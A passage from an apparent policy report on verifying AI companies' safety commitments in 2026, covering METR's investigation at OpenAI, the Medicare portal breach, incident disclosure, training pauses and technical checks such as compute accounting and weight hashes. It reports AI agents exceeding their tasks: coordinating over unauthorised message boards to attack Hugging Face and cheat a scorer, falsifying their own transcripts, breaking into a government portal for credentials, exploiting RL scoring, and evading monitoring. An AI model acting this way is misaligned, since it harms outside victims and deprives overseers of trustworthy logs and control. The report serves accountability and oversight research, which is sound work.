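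The main advantage of embedded evaluators over ordinary auditors is that they can observe decisions as they are made. An auditor who arrives in June has to reconstruct a decision made in March from whatever the staff wrote down, while an embedded evaluator could have attended the meeting, read the test results beforehand and asked why the team cut a test short. Embedded evaluators can also notice problems that nobody thought to include in an audit's scope.

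Working so closely with a company can also weaken an evaluator's independence. After a year, the evaluator may have friends on the team and hope for a job there. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit work. Rotating evaluators between companies would also help, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced an appointment by December 2026. It is also unclear which systems and meetings the evaluators could see, and whether they could publish a finding over the company's objection.

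The right to publish matters most if the evaluator finds something serious. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) has warned that non-disclosure agreements can limit what outside testers tell the public. An evaluator might find that a company had broken a commitment and be unable to say so. A company could reasonably insist on keeping trade secrets and unfixed weaknesses confidential, but it would have more trouble justifying a veto over a statement such as "the company released this model before completing its safety review", which reveals no technical information.

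An embedded evaluator could also serve as the "auditor or evaluator" that the Accord requires, but only if the evaluator assesses the company's controls as well as its models.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

A short investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026 gives some idea of what outsiders can learn inside a company. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited the testing organisation METR to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the findings and the conditions under which the investigators worked.

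#### What the investigators were given

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at about $400,000. This free access made the investigation affordable, but also meant that OpenAI supplied the main tool for analysing its own records.

The investigation was originally planned to last two days. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. METR questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out gaps. OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simpler search for agents that had used the same unauthorised message board. The two sets overlapped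 and contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts in total.

The extra visits improved the findings. Until the third visit, METR thought a label in the agents' messages referred to a project phase, when it was an agent's name. A report based on the first two days would have contained that mistake and covered far fewer agents.

METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. It could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had less freedom than the term "embedded evaluator" suggests. It also could not question the main model involved, an internal research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

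#### What METR established

About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a way to cheat. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

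To check whether its records were complete enough to support these conclusions, METR drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this, it estimated that agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Because many transcripts had gaps, it estimated that it could see a little over 90% of the activity.

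The agents had also tampered with at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, which contained false records of what an agent had done. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out. An auditor who relies on a company's logs therefore has to consider that a model may have altered them without the company's knowledge.

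#### What METR could not check

OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part and how they reasoned and cooperated. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another. METR therefore did not audit OpenAI's controls, and an investigation with the same scope would not satisfy the Accord. METR established that agents had attacked another company, but not whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps to stop them.

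OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training in May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. METR could not determine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR had said before the investigation that a full inquiry, including into the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

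METR took several of OpenAI's statements on trust. For example, OpenAI attested that METR was not missing any critical steps between 26 June and 6 July, a period from which METR saw only one transcript. OpenAI also attested that it had not redacted the transcripts it supplied. METR saw no sign of redaction, but it could not compare the transcripts with the originals.

Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so METR analysed them using agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running the same model. METR noticed no deliberate deception but wrote, "We cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied". Running part of the analysis on another company's model would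 have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let its confidential records leave its systems or bring the other model into them.

#### Who controlled the report

METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited METR's public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some information about how the main model was trained and used.

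METR stated at the top of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text noted it. If the two sides had disagreed about an important redaction, METR would have had to change that statement, and readers would have known that something important was missing, even if not what it was. Other evaluators could adopt this safeguard with almost no extra work.

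OpenAI's comments led METR to change some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone, in addition to the redactions. METR acknowledged that it relies on good relations with AI companies and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

Readers can fairly object that OpenAI received credit for an independent investigation while it controlled the scope, data and redactions. But the report contains much that embarrasses the company, and OpenAI supplied more data when METR asked. Much of what the public knows about the investigation's limits comes from METR itself. A better arrangement would have let METR choose the dates and questions and given it time to examine the safeguards.

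### Levels of assurance

METR spent several pages explaining how far readers could rely on its findings. A standard scale would make that easier to communicate and help people compare audits of different companies. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor can offer | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Findings mainly about particular systems, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
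| AAL-2 | A broader view of the company's risks, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Greater confidence, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The Decoder reported that the highest level is meant to provide "treaty-grade" assurance, strong enough for parties that have little reason to trust each other. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) called the difficulty of reaching it the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. An AI developer might similarly show auditors a safer model than the one it uses, or hide records of a risky experiment from them. METR's experience suggests that an audit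 that could rule out deception by the company would also have to detect false records created by its models.

METR's investigation is hard to place on this scale. The investigators read the agents' unedited reasoning and questioned staff, which is deeper access than most outside testers get. But they examined only one incident and relied on OpenAI for the data, so their work could not support the company-wide conclusions that AAL-2 requires.

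The levels would mean little if auditors could choose their own, so Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation for auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Until such a body exists, readers would have to judge an auditor's claimed level from the published description of the work.

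Some of the proposal's supporters have a stake in the market it would create. Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits. The Decoder listed the AI Underwriting Company among AVERI's funders, along with employees of leading AI companies. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which now offers a certification for AI agents jointly with the professional body for American accountants. Other authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate frontier models. These ties are a reason to look carefully at who would set the accreditation rules. They matter less for the levels, which anyone can use to ask how much an auditor saw and how much they took on trust.

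The Accord does not require a particular level. If each company published its intended level when it named its auditor, customers and officials would know before the first report how thorough the audit was meant to be.

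## Incident reports and insiders

When an AI agent breaks into someone else's computer system, the incident shows how the AI company's controls worked in practice, without a test or an audit. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice and another four to email the agency that runs the site, which might never have found out otherwise.

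### The breach of the Medicare portal

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to the company's statement, as summarised in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way into the non-public part of the Medicare statistics portal. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

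In November a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the timeline below from them. All times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
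| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

News reports usually put the gap between the breach and the email at 84 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, for example, counted from 18 June, the California date when the agent got in, to 10 September, the Australian date when the email arrived. In a single time zone, the gap is 83 days.

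Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Of the 97 days before the public knew, 54 passed because of poor detection by both OpenAI and the Australian government. OpenAI then chose to keep investigating for 29 days before it told anyone. Another nine days passed while the news travelled through the government, partly because OpenAI had written to a mailbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day.

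### What one incident proves

The breach proves that OpenAI's controls failed at least once to keep an agent within its task, and that its monitoring missed the failure for weeks. Whether OpenAI also broke a promise depends on which promises it had made by June. The Accord's clause on models that hack other systems cannot apply, because OpenAI signed the Accord more than three months later.

A single incident is also weak evidence of how often a control fails. OpenAI found the Medicare case in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. The failure rate could still be tiny, since one failure in every ten million runs would produce a hundred incidents in a billion runs. But nobody outside OpenAI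 can calculate the rate, because the review was unfinished and many of the runs may have had no internet access, and so no opportunity to attack anyone.

A period without reported incidents is just as hard to interpret. Suppose one company's agents escape once a year and its monitoring catches every escape, while another company's agents escape ten times a year and its monitoring catches one escape in ten. Both would report about one incident a year on average. A third company with no monitoring would report none and look the safest. When a company improves its detection, its incident count may rise even if its agents escape less often.

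For this reason, the reliability of a claim to have found nothing depends on how the search was done. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "and we have looked". His statement is better evidence than silence, but it would be stronger if it included the number of runs searched, the dates they covered and the method. OpenAI gave more detail, saying that it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reported that the review went back to November 2025.

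OpenAI has also claimed that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare breach and alerted staff immediately. An outside auditor could check this by replaying the June run's records through the current system. The auditor would also need to test other kinds of intrusion, because a system that OpenAI improved after this breach should at least catch the same one again.

### Whether OpenAI missed a deadline

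No voluntary commitment appears to have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government by a particular date. The 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments contain no deadline for warning the victim of an incident. Three other sets of rules have reporting deadlines, but none clearly applied.

| Rule | Deadline | Why it may not have applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed | Five days from awareness for a serious cybersecurity breach | Reports go to European authorities, and the breach happened in Australia |
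| California's SB 53, a binding law | 15 days from discovery of a critical safety incident | The definition requires death, injury, catastrophic harm or certain kinds of deception by a model |
| OpenAI's own reporting framework | Six or 12 business days for simpler cases | OpenAI published it after it had emailed Services Australia, and complex cases have no fixed deadline |

The European code comes closest. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the code's deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. If the code covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI had until about 17 August to report it to the EU's AI Office. That report would have been confidential and would not have satisfied Australian officials.

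OpenAI published its own policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September, together with six reports on other incidents. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* described the policy's three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that affect outsiders, go on a slow track with no timetable. The six reports did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks.

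OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". This is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time and a wrong detail can mislead. But the email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and an official briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. OpenAI's statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Unless OpenAI was using the word in two senses, the notice was wrong despite the wait, and the Australian government would have lost nothing by receiving an incomplete notice in August and a correction later.

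Kwon said that the company would now notify affected parties immediately and give them regular updates. To make that promise checkable, OpenAI would have to specify when the notice period begins. If "immediately" means after the company has confirmed the facts, the 29-day delay could happen again. A better rule would require OpenAI to notify the victim and the national cybersecurity agency within 72 hours of its security staff first recording a suspected intrusion. Under that rule, notice in the Medicare case would have been due on 15 August. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers weaknesses it finds in other people's software, already allows it to inform government response bodies in some circumstances.

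### Who spoke first

The Medicare breach was one of several incidents during testing and training that companies or outsiders made public in 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* noted that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they occurred. The Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

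| Incident | Who made it public | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July | Three days after the attack ended |
| OpenAI agents fill a dormant German wiki with about 18,000 posts | Press reports, which OpenAI then confirmed | Unclear, but OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew for weeks |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal, 19 June | The Australian government, on 24 September | 97 days |
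| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Anthropic, on 30 July | Up to about four months |
| Incidents at Meta and Moonshot AI | The companies | Months |
| Incidents in OpenAI's first six reports | OpenAI, on 16 September | At least 38 to 114 days after discovery |

The last row uses the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, which run from 25 May to 9 August. The delay from incident to publication can be much longer. In one case, OpenAI asked a model to list large lakes, and the model uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source. The Indian Express dated what appears to be the same incident to October 2025, which would mean OpenAI took about seven months to find it and almost four more to publish it.

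Hugging Face gave the fastest public notice because it detected the attack on its own systems, but it could not establish who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A victim's records can show that an intrusion happened, but identifying the model and the control that failed usually also requires the developer's records.

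Services Australia did not notice the breach, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The public relies more on developers to report incidents when victims are less able to detect them. Victims may also prefer silence. In September, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Counting all 97 days against OpenAI would overlook that plan.

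The wiki incident shows how a company can leave out a case through how it classifies the case. OpenAI said it had treated the agents' posts as a research finding about misalignment, and the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. The Next Web pointed out that an abandoned wiki full of posts does not fit neatly into the European code's categories either. A promise to report "security incidents" would probably not have covered the posts, although anyone interested in whether OpenAI could control its agents would have wanted to know about them.

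### Employees as a source

If neither the victim nor the company reports an incident, an employee may be the only other person who can. Employees know whether a team skipped a test, when managers first heard of a problem and whether people follow a published policy.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. California's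 general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected violations of law.

These protections fit voluntary commitments badly. If an OpenAI engineer had learned of the Medicare breach on 12 August and told the Australian government the next day, SB 53 would probably not have protected the engineer. A foreign government is not on the law's list of recipients, and an agent that copies aggregate statistics is unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk. The law would not have protected the engineer for telling a journalist either.

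Companies could close part of this gap themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company wrote a voluntary promise into that framework, breaking the promise could violate the law, and a covered employee could report the violation with legal protection. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it doesn't cover breaking a promise made to the White House.

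Contracts can stop employees from sharing useful information. A non-disclosure agreement bars them from revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement can bar them from criticising the company at all. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement terms or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from most such terms. SB 53 bars contract terms that prevent the disclosures it protects, but a company may still enforce confidentiality over everything else.

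Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag an incident and ask for publication, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. An employee who disagrees with their decision has no outside body to appeal to. OpenAI could at least publish how many incidents employees flagged and how many of those it decided not to disclose.

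#### When to believe an insider

An insider's account is useful for verification if it concerns a specific promise and event. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he said that people in the industry had good reason to think AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning may be important, but it is a forecast and does not show whether Anthropic kept any commitment. The employee who said that OpenAI had "basically failed" at its testing of GPT-4o described a past event, which other people and internal records could confirm or contradict.

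It also matters whether the person saw the event or heard about it from colleagues. A dated document is better than either, because others can check it without trusting the witness. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson replied that the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation, which leaves open when the leaders knew. A dated internal message with a list of recipients would resolve that. Without such a record, a second witness would help, but only if they learned of the events independently and were not repeating the same office rumour.

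An insider with a grudge or shares in a rival can still be right, so a motive is a reason to check the claim against records rather than dismiss it. Anonymous accounts are harder to test, but a journalist or regulator who knows the insider's identity can check their job and what they had access to, then report what they found.

### Punishing companies that disclose

OpenAI itself reported the Medicare breach, and was then criticised by the prime minister, summoned to Sydney to explain itself and threatened with legal consequences. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that a government taskforce would consider whether the company had committed a crime. Another developer that finds a similar breach in its records might conclude it is safer to say nothing.

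A calculation shows when this fear is justified. Let *D* be the cost to a company of disclosing an incident, *C* the cost if it hides the incident and someone finds out, and *p* the chance that someone does. A company that cares only about cost will disclose if *D* is less than *p* × *C*. If disclosure costs $5 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the company will disclose only if being caught would cost it more than $50 million. A non-binding commitment carries no fine for concealment, so *C* consists mostly of lost trust and whatever other laws impose. Auditors, protected employees and victims who are better able to detect incidents all raise *p*.

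Reducing *D* to zero would also encourage disclosure, but critics can fairly object that a company that faces no consequences for a disclosed failure has less reason to prevent the next one. It might even be praised for transparency after each incident. In practice, a company that discloses a failure usually still has to repair the damage and face its customers. The better answer is to treat the failure separately from the delay in reporting it. Much of Albanese's criticism concerned how late OpenAI's notice came and where the company sent it. Punishing those faults gives the next company a reason to report sooner, but a government removes that reason if it punishes a promptly reported accident just as harshly.

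Aviation has decades of experience with this problem. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident some weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. The US aviation regulator then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

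Denmark went further in 2001 and required air traffic controllers to report incidents, while protecting those who did from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The figures are not directly comparable because the new system covered more kinds of event, but the increase is much too large to reflect a sudden decline in safety. Controllers had evidently left many incidents unreported under the old system.

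The aviation model suits AI employees better than AI companies. Pilots and controllers report as individuals and rarely profit from an unsafe procedure, whereas an AI company may have saved money by neglecting the control that failed. An independent body could take confidential reports from AI researchers, remove their names and publish the lessons, without excusing their employers. As with NASA's system, the reports would show what kinds of failure occur but not how often, because reporting is voluntary.

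OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents. A legal deadline would help, but it would not guarantee prompt notice. Services Australia must report breaches of personal data under a binding scheme, but according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, auditors found that it sent 117 of its 165 notices over seven years to the regulator 50 or more days after learning of the breach. In most of the agency's recent cases, criminals had tricked customers into giving up their passwords, which is quite different from an intrusion by an AI agent. Even so, OpenAI's 29 days were faster than most of the agency's notices. The auditors could measure these delays because they had the date on which the agency learned of each breach. No voluntary commitment yet requires an AI company to hand over that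 record.

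## Technical measurements of training and models

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they had paused some of their AI training after their models broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused again in September. Outsiders could not measure whether the training had stopped. Researchers have proposed several methods that could help, such as counting computing operations and building checks into the chips, but most need access that no developer is known to have given.

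### The pauses of 2026

The August announcements were about reinforcement learning (RL), a late stage of training. The model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks and the scoring software together form an RL environment.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the summer pauses. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's terms for the September pause.

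| Pause | What stopped | Dates | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL training on its latest models intended for release | "Two-week", with no start or end date | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | "Several weeks", with no dates | Apparently, training in lower-risk environments |
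| OpenAI, September | All training, testing and use with tools of its "most capable models" | Began between 20 and 27 September, ended 1 October | Apparently, work on less capable models |

OpenAI's largest planned RL run was separate from the two-week pause and was still on hold when the company announced the pause. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

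Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some RL environments for several weeks. Both statements can be true, because a company can remove some environments and train the same model in the others. But without dates for the pause, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic had already stopped part of its training when it made that argument.

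The September pause comes closest to a commitment, because OpenAI announced it while it was in force and gave conditions for ending it. The company would first confirm that it had closed the gap that had let an agent reach the internet, and then have people or software attack the system to look for others. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For 22 days, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought training was still paused. OpenAI did not break a commitment by waiting, because it had not promised to announce the restart.

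Release dates would not have revealed the August pause either. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported Altman as saying that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Some online commenters quoted in the article suspected that a company could use safety as an excuse when a training run was going badly. Measurements of computing could in principle show whether the training stopped, which is enough to verify a promise to pause, though they can't show the company's motives.

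### Counting computing operations

Training a model takes a very large number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Compute accounting estimates how many operations a company's chips could have performed and compares that total with the work the company declared.

1. Count the chips, from sales records, visits to data centres or the company's own inventory.
2. Multiply by each chip's maximum speed in operations per second.
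3. Multiply by utilisation, the share of that maximum the chips achieve. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.
4. Multiply by the number of seconds in the period.
5. Subtract the training, research and customer use that the company has declared, and ask about anything left over.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 14 days, or 1,209,600 seconds.

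100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1,209,600 ≈ 4.8 × 10^25 operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so this cluster could complete more than two such runs in two weeks. The size of the cluster is realistic. OpenAI's Aidan Clark said the company used more than 100,000 chips at a data centre in Texas for the first stage of training Astra, according to another report by Yicai (第一财经), *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026). The chip speed is roughly that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, at the numerical precision commonly used for training. Newer chips are more than twice as fast.

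The example assumes that every chip works on the same run for the whole fortnight and that an outsider knows the utilisation. In practice the outsider would have to guess the utilisation. At 30% the total is 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and at 50% it is 6.0 × 10^25. The difference is larger than the estimated number of operations used to train GPT-4. A company could therefore hide a substantial run within the uncertainty about its utilisation, even if the outsider had counted every chip correctly.

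Internal records would narrow this margin. Over 14 days, 100,000 chips provide 1.4 million chip-days. If a company recorded 900,000 as customer use, 300,000 as research and 60,000 as repairs and idle time, 140,000 would be unexplained. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for 4.8 × 10^24 operations, nearly a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4, so a reviewer would have good reason to ask how the company had used them. But if the company had labelled those chip-days "customer use", the records would show no gap, so the reviewer also needs a way to check the labels.

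#### Why power and chip use can't show a pause

Each chip in the example draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the servers, network and cooling, so the cluster would need about 140 megawatts. An outsider could estimate the size of such a site from its power connection or from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and might notice if the whole site shut down.

A company that pauses one training run has little reason to shut down its chips. If it has customers waiting or other research to do, it can reassign the chips within hours, and power use will barely change. OpenAI's new safeguards also require computing, equal to roughly 20% of what is used to run the models they monitor.

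Large training runs sometimes leave a recognisable pattern in a site's power use, which rises and falls as thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, treats these swings as a problem for the electricity grid and describes ways to smooth them. A company that smoothed its power use would also remove the pattern that an outsider was looking for.

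Reinforcement learning (RL) is especially hard to distinguish from customer use because much of the work in an RL run consists of the model writing answers or using software, as it does for customers. A chip performs almost the same operations when the model writes a program for a customer as when it writes one to be scored in training.

The reliable difference between training and ordinary customer use is that training changes the model's weights. To verify a pause in reinforcement learning, a reviewer would therefore have to check whether the weights changed.

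### Hashes of model weights

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character string for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single number in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

When a developer delivers a model for government testing, the name "GPT-6 Astra" could refer to several versions. A hash of the weights identifies the version tested. The tester would calculate the hash during the test, and the tester or an auditor would calculate it again on release day from the copy that serves customers. If the hashes match, the weights are identical. For a model with a trillion weights stored in two bytes each, one processor reading a gigabyte per second would need about 33 minutes to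 calculate the hash.

The hash reveals almost nothing about the model, so the developer could publish it. The tester needs more access, because if the developer only sends both hashes, the tester has to trust that they came from the right files. The tester has to calculate the hashes, or watch trusted software do it, and also confirm that the servers are running the file in question.

Two different hashes show that something changed, but not what or how much. A developer might retrain a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, remove its existing refusals, or store its weights less precisely to save money. Each change produces a new hash, but the hashes don't show which copy is more dangerous, so a mismatch is a reason to test the model again.

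Two systems with matching weight hashes can still behave differently if they have different instructions, tools or filters. UK AISI tested Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off. This probably didn't change the hash of Astra's weights, because developers usually run such filters as separate software. A record of the tested system therefore needs hashes of the filters and settings too.

Users who can't download a model's weights to calculate a hash can sometimes detect a substitution from the model's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from Meta's published weights, and found statistical differences in 11 of 31 cases. Some of the differences may have come from harmless changes to save computing. The method requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison, so for a closed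 model such as Astra, only the developer or a tester with an approved copy could use it.

### Logs that expose later changes

Hashes can also protect a company's records. In a tamper-evident log, every entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If someone alters Monday's entry on Friday, its hash no longer matches the one recorded on Tuesday, and repairing Tuesday's entry creates a mismatch on Wednesday. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the company sends the latest hash to an outsider every day. The company can keep the entries confidential until a reviewer needs to see them. The reviewer can then check them against the hashes the outsider received.

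Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued security certificates. No AI developer appears to use one to prove to outsiders that it has kept a safety commitment.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had learned to exploit the scoring. The company returned to weights saved before the problem appeared and changed the environments. If Anthropic had logged a hash of the weights every day, a reviewer could have seen the hash change for three days and then return to its earlier value. If a company paused training, such a log would show when the weights stopped changing and when they began to change again.

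A tamper-evident log cannot be used to detect that someone wrote a false entry or left one out. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, although the two groups had not verified the fixes. A company could also log one training run and conduct another on chips not connected to the logging system.

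### Checks built into chips

Yonadav Shavit tried to close that gap in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which introduced a detailed three-part proposal for verifying rules about large training runs. The Chinchilla in the title is an earlier Google DeepMind model.

- Software built into each chip occasionally saves evidence of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
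- The developer keeps enough information about each run to prove how it arrived at those weights.
- Authorities track the supply of chips, so that nobody can secretly collect enough of them for a large run.

Suppose a company pauses training on its main cluster of 100,000 chips but continues a hidden run on 1,000 of them. If inspectors pick 299 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of including at least one from the hidden run. They would then find evidence of undeclared weights, or of declared weights that had continued to change. The calculation assumes that nobody can falsify the chips' records and that the inspectors' list includes every chip, because even examining the whole list would not detect a run on unlisted chips.

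The hidden run in this example would perform about 4.8 × 10^23 operations in 14 days, 1% of the cluster's total, and compute accounting alone would almost certainly miss it. An agreement about RL could concern a run this small, because a developer can change a model's behaviour with much less computing than it took to create the model.

Part of the necessary technology exists. Nvidia's H100 can use a secret key inside the chip to sign a statement about its identity and the software that controls it. Customers use this feature, called attestation, to check that a cloud provider's hardware is genuine and protects their data. Attestation doesn't produce the history of weights that Shavit proposed, and an expert with physical control of a chip might be able to extract its key.

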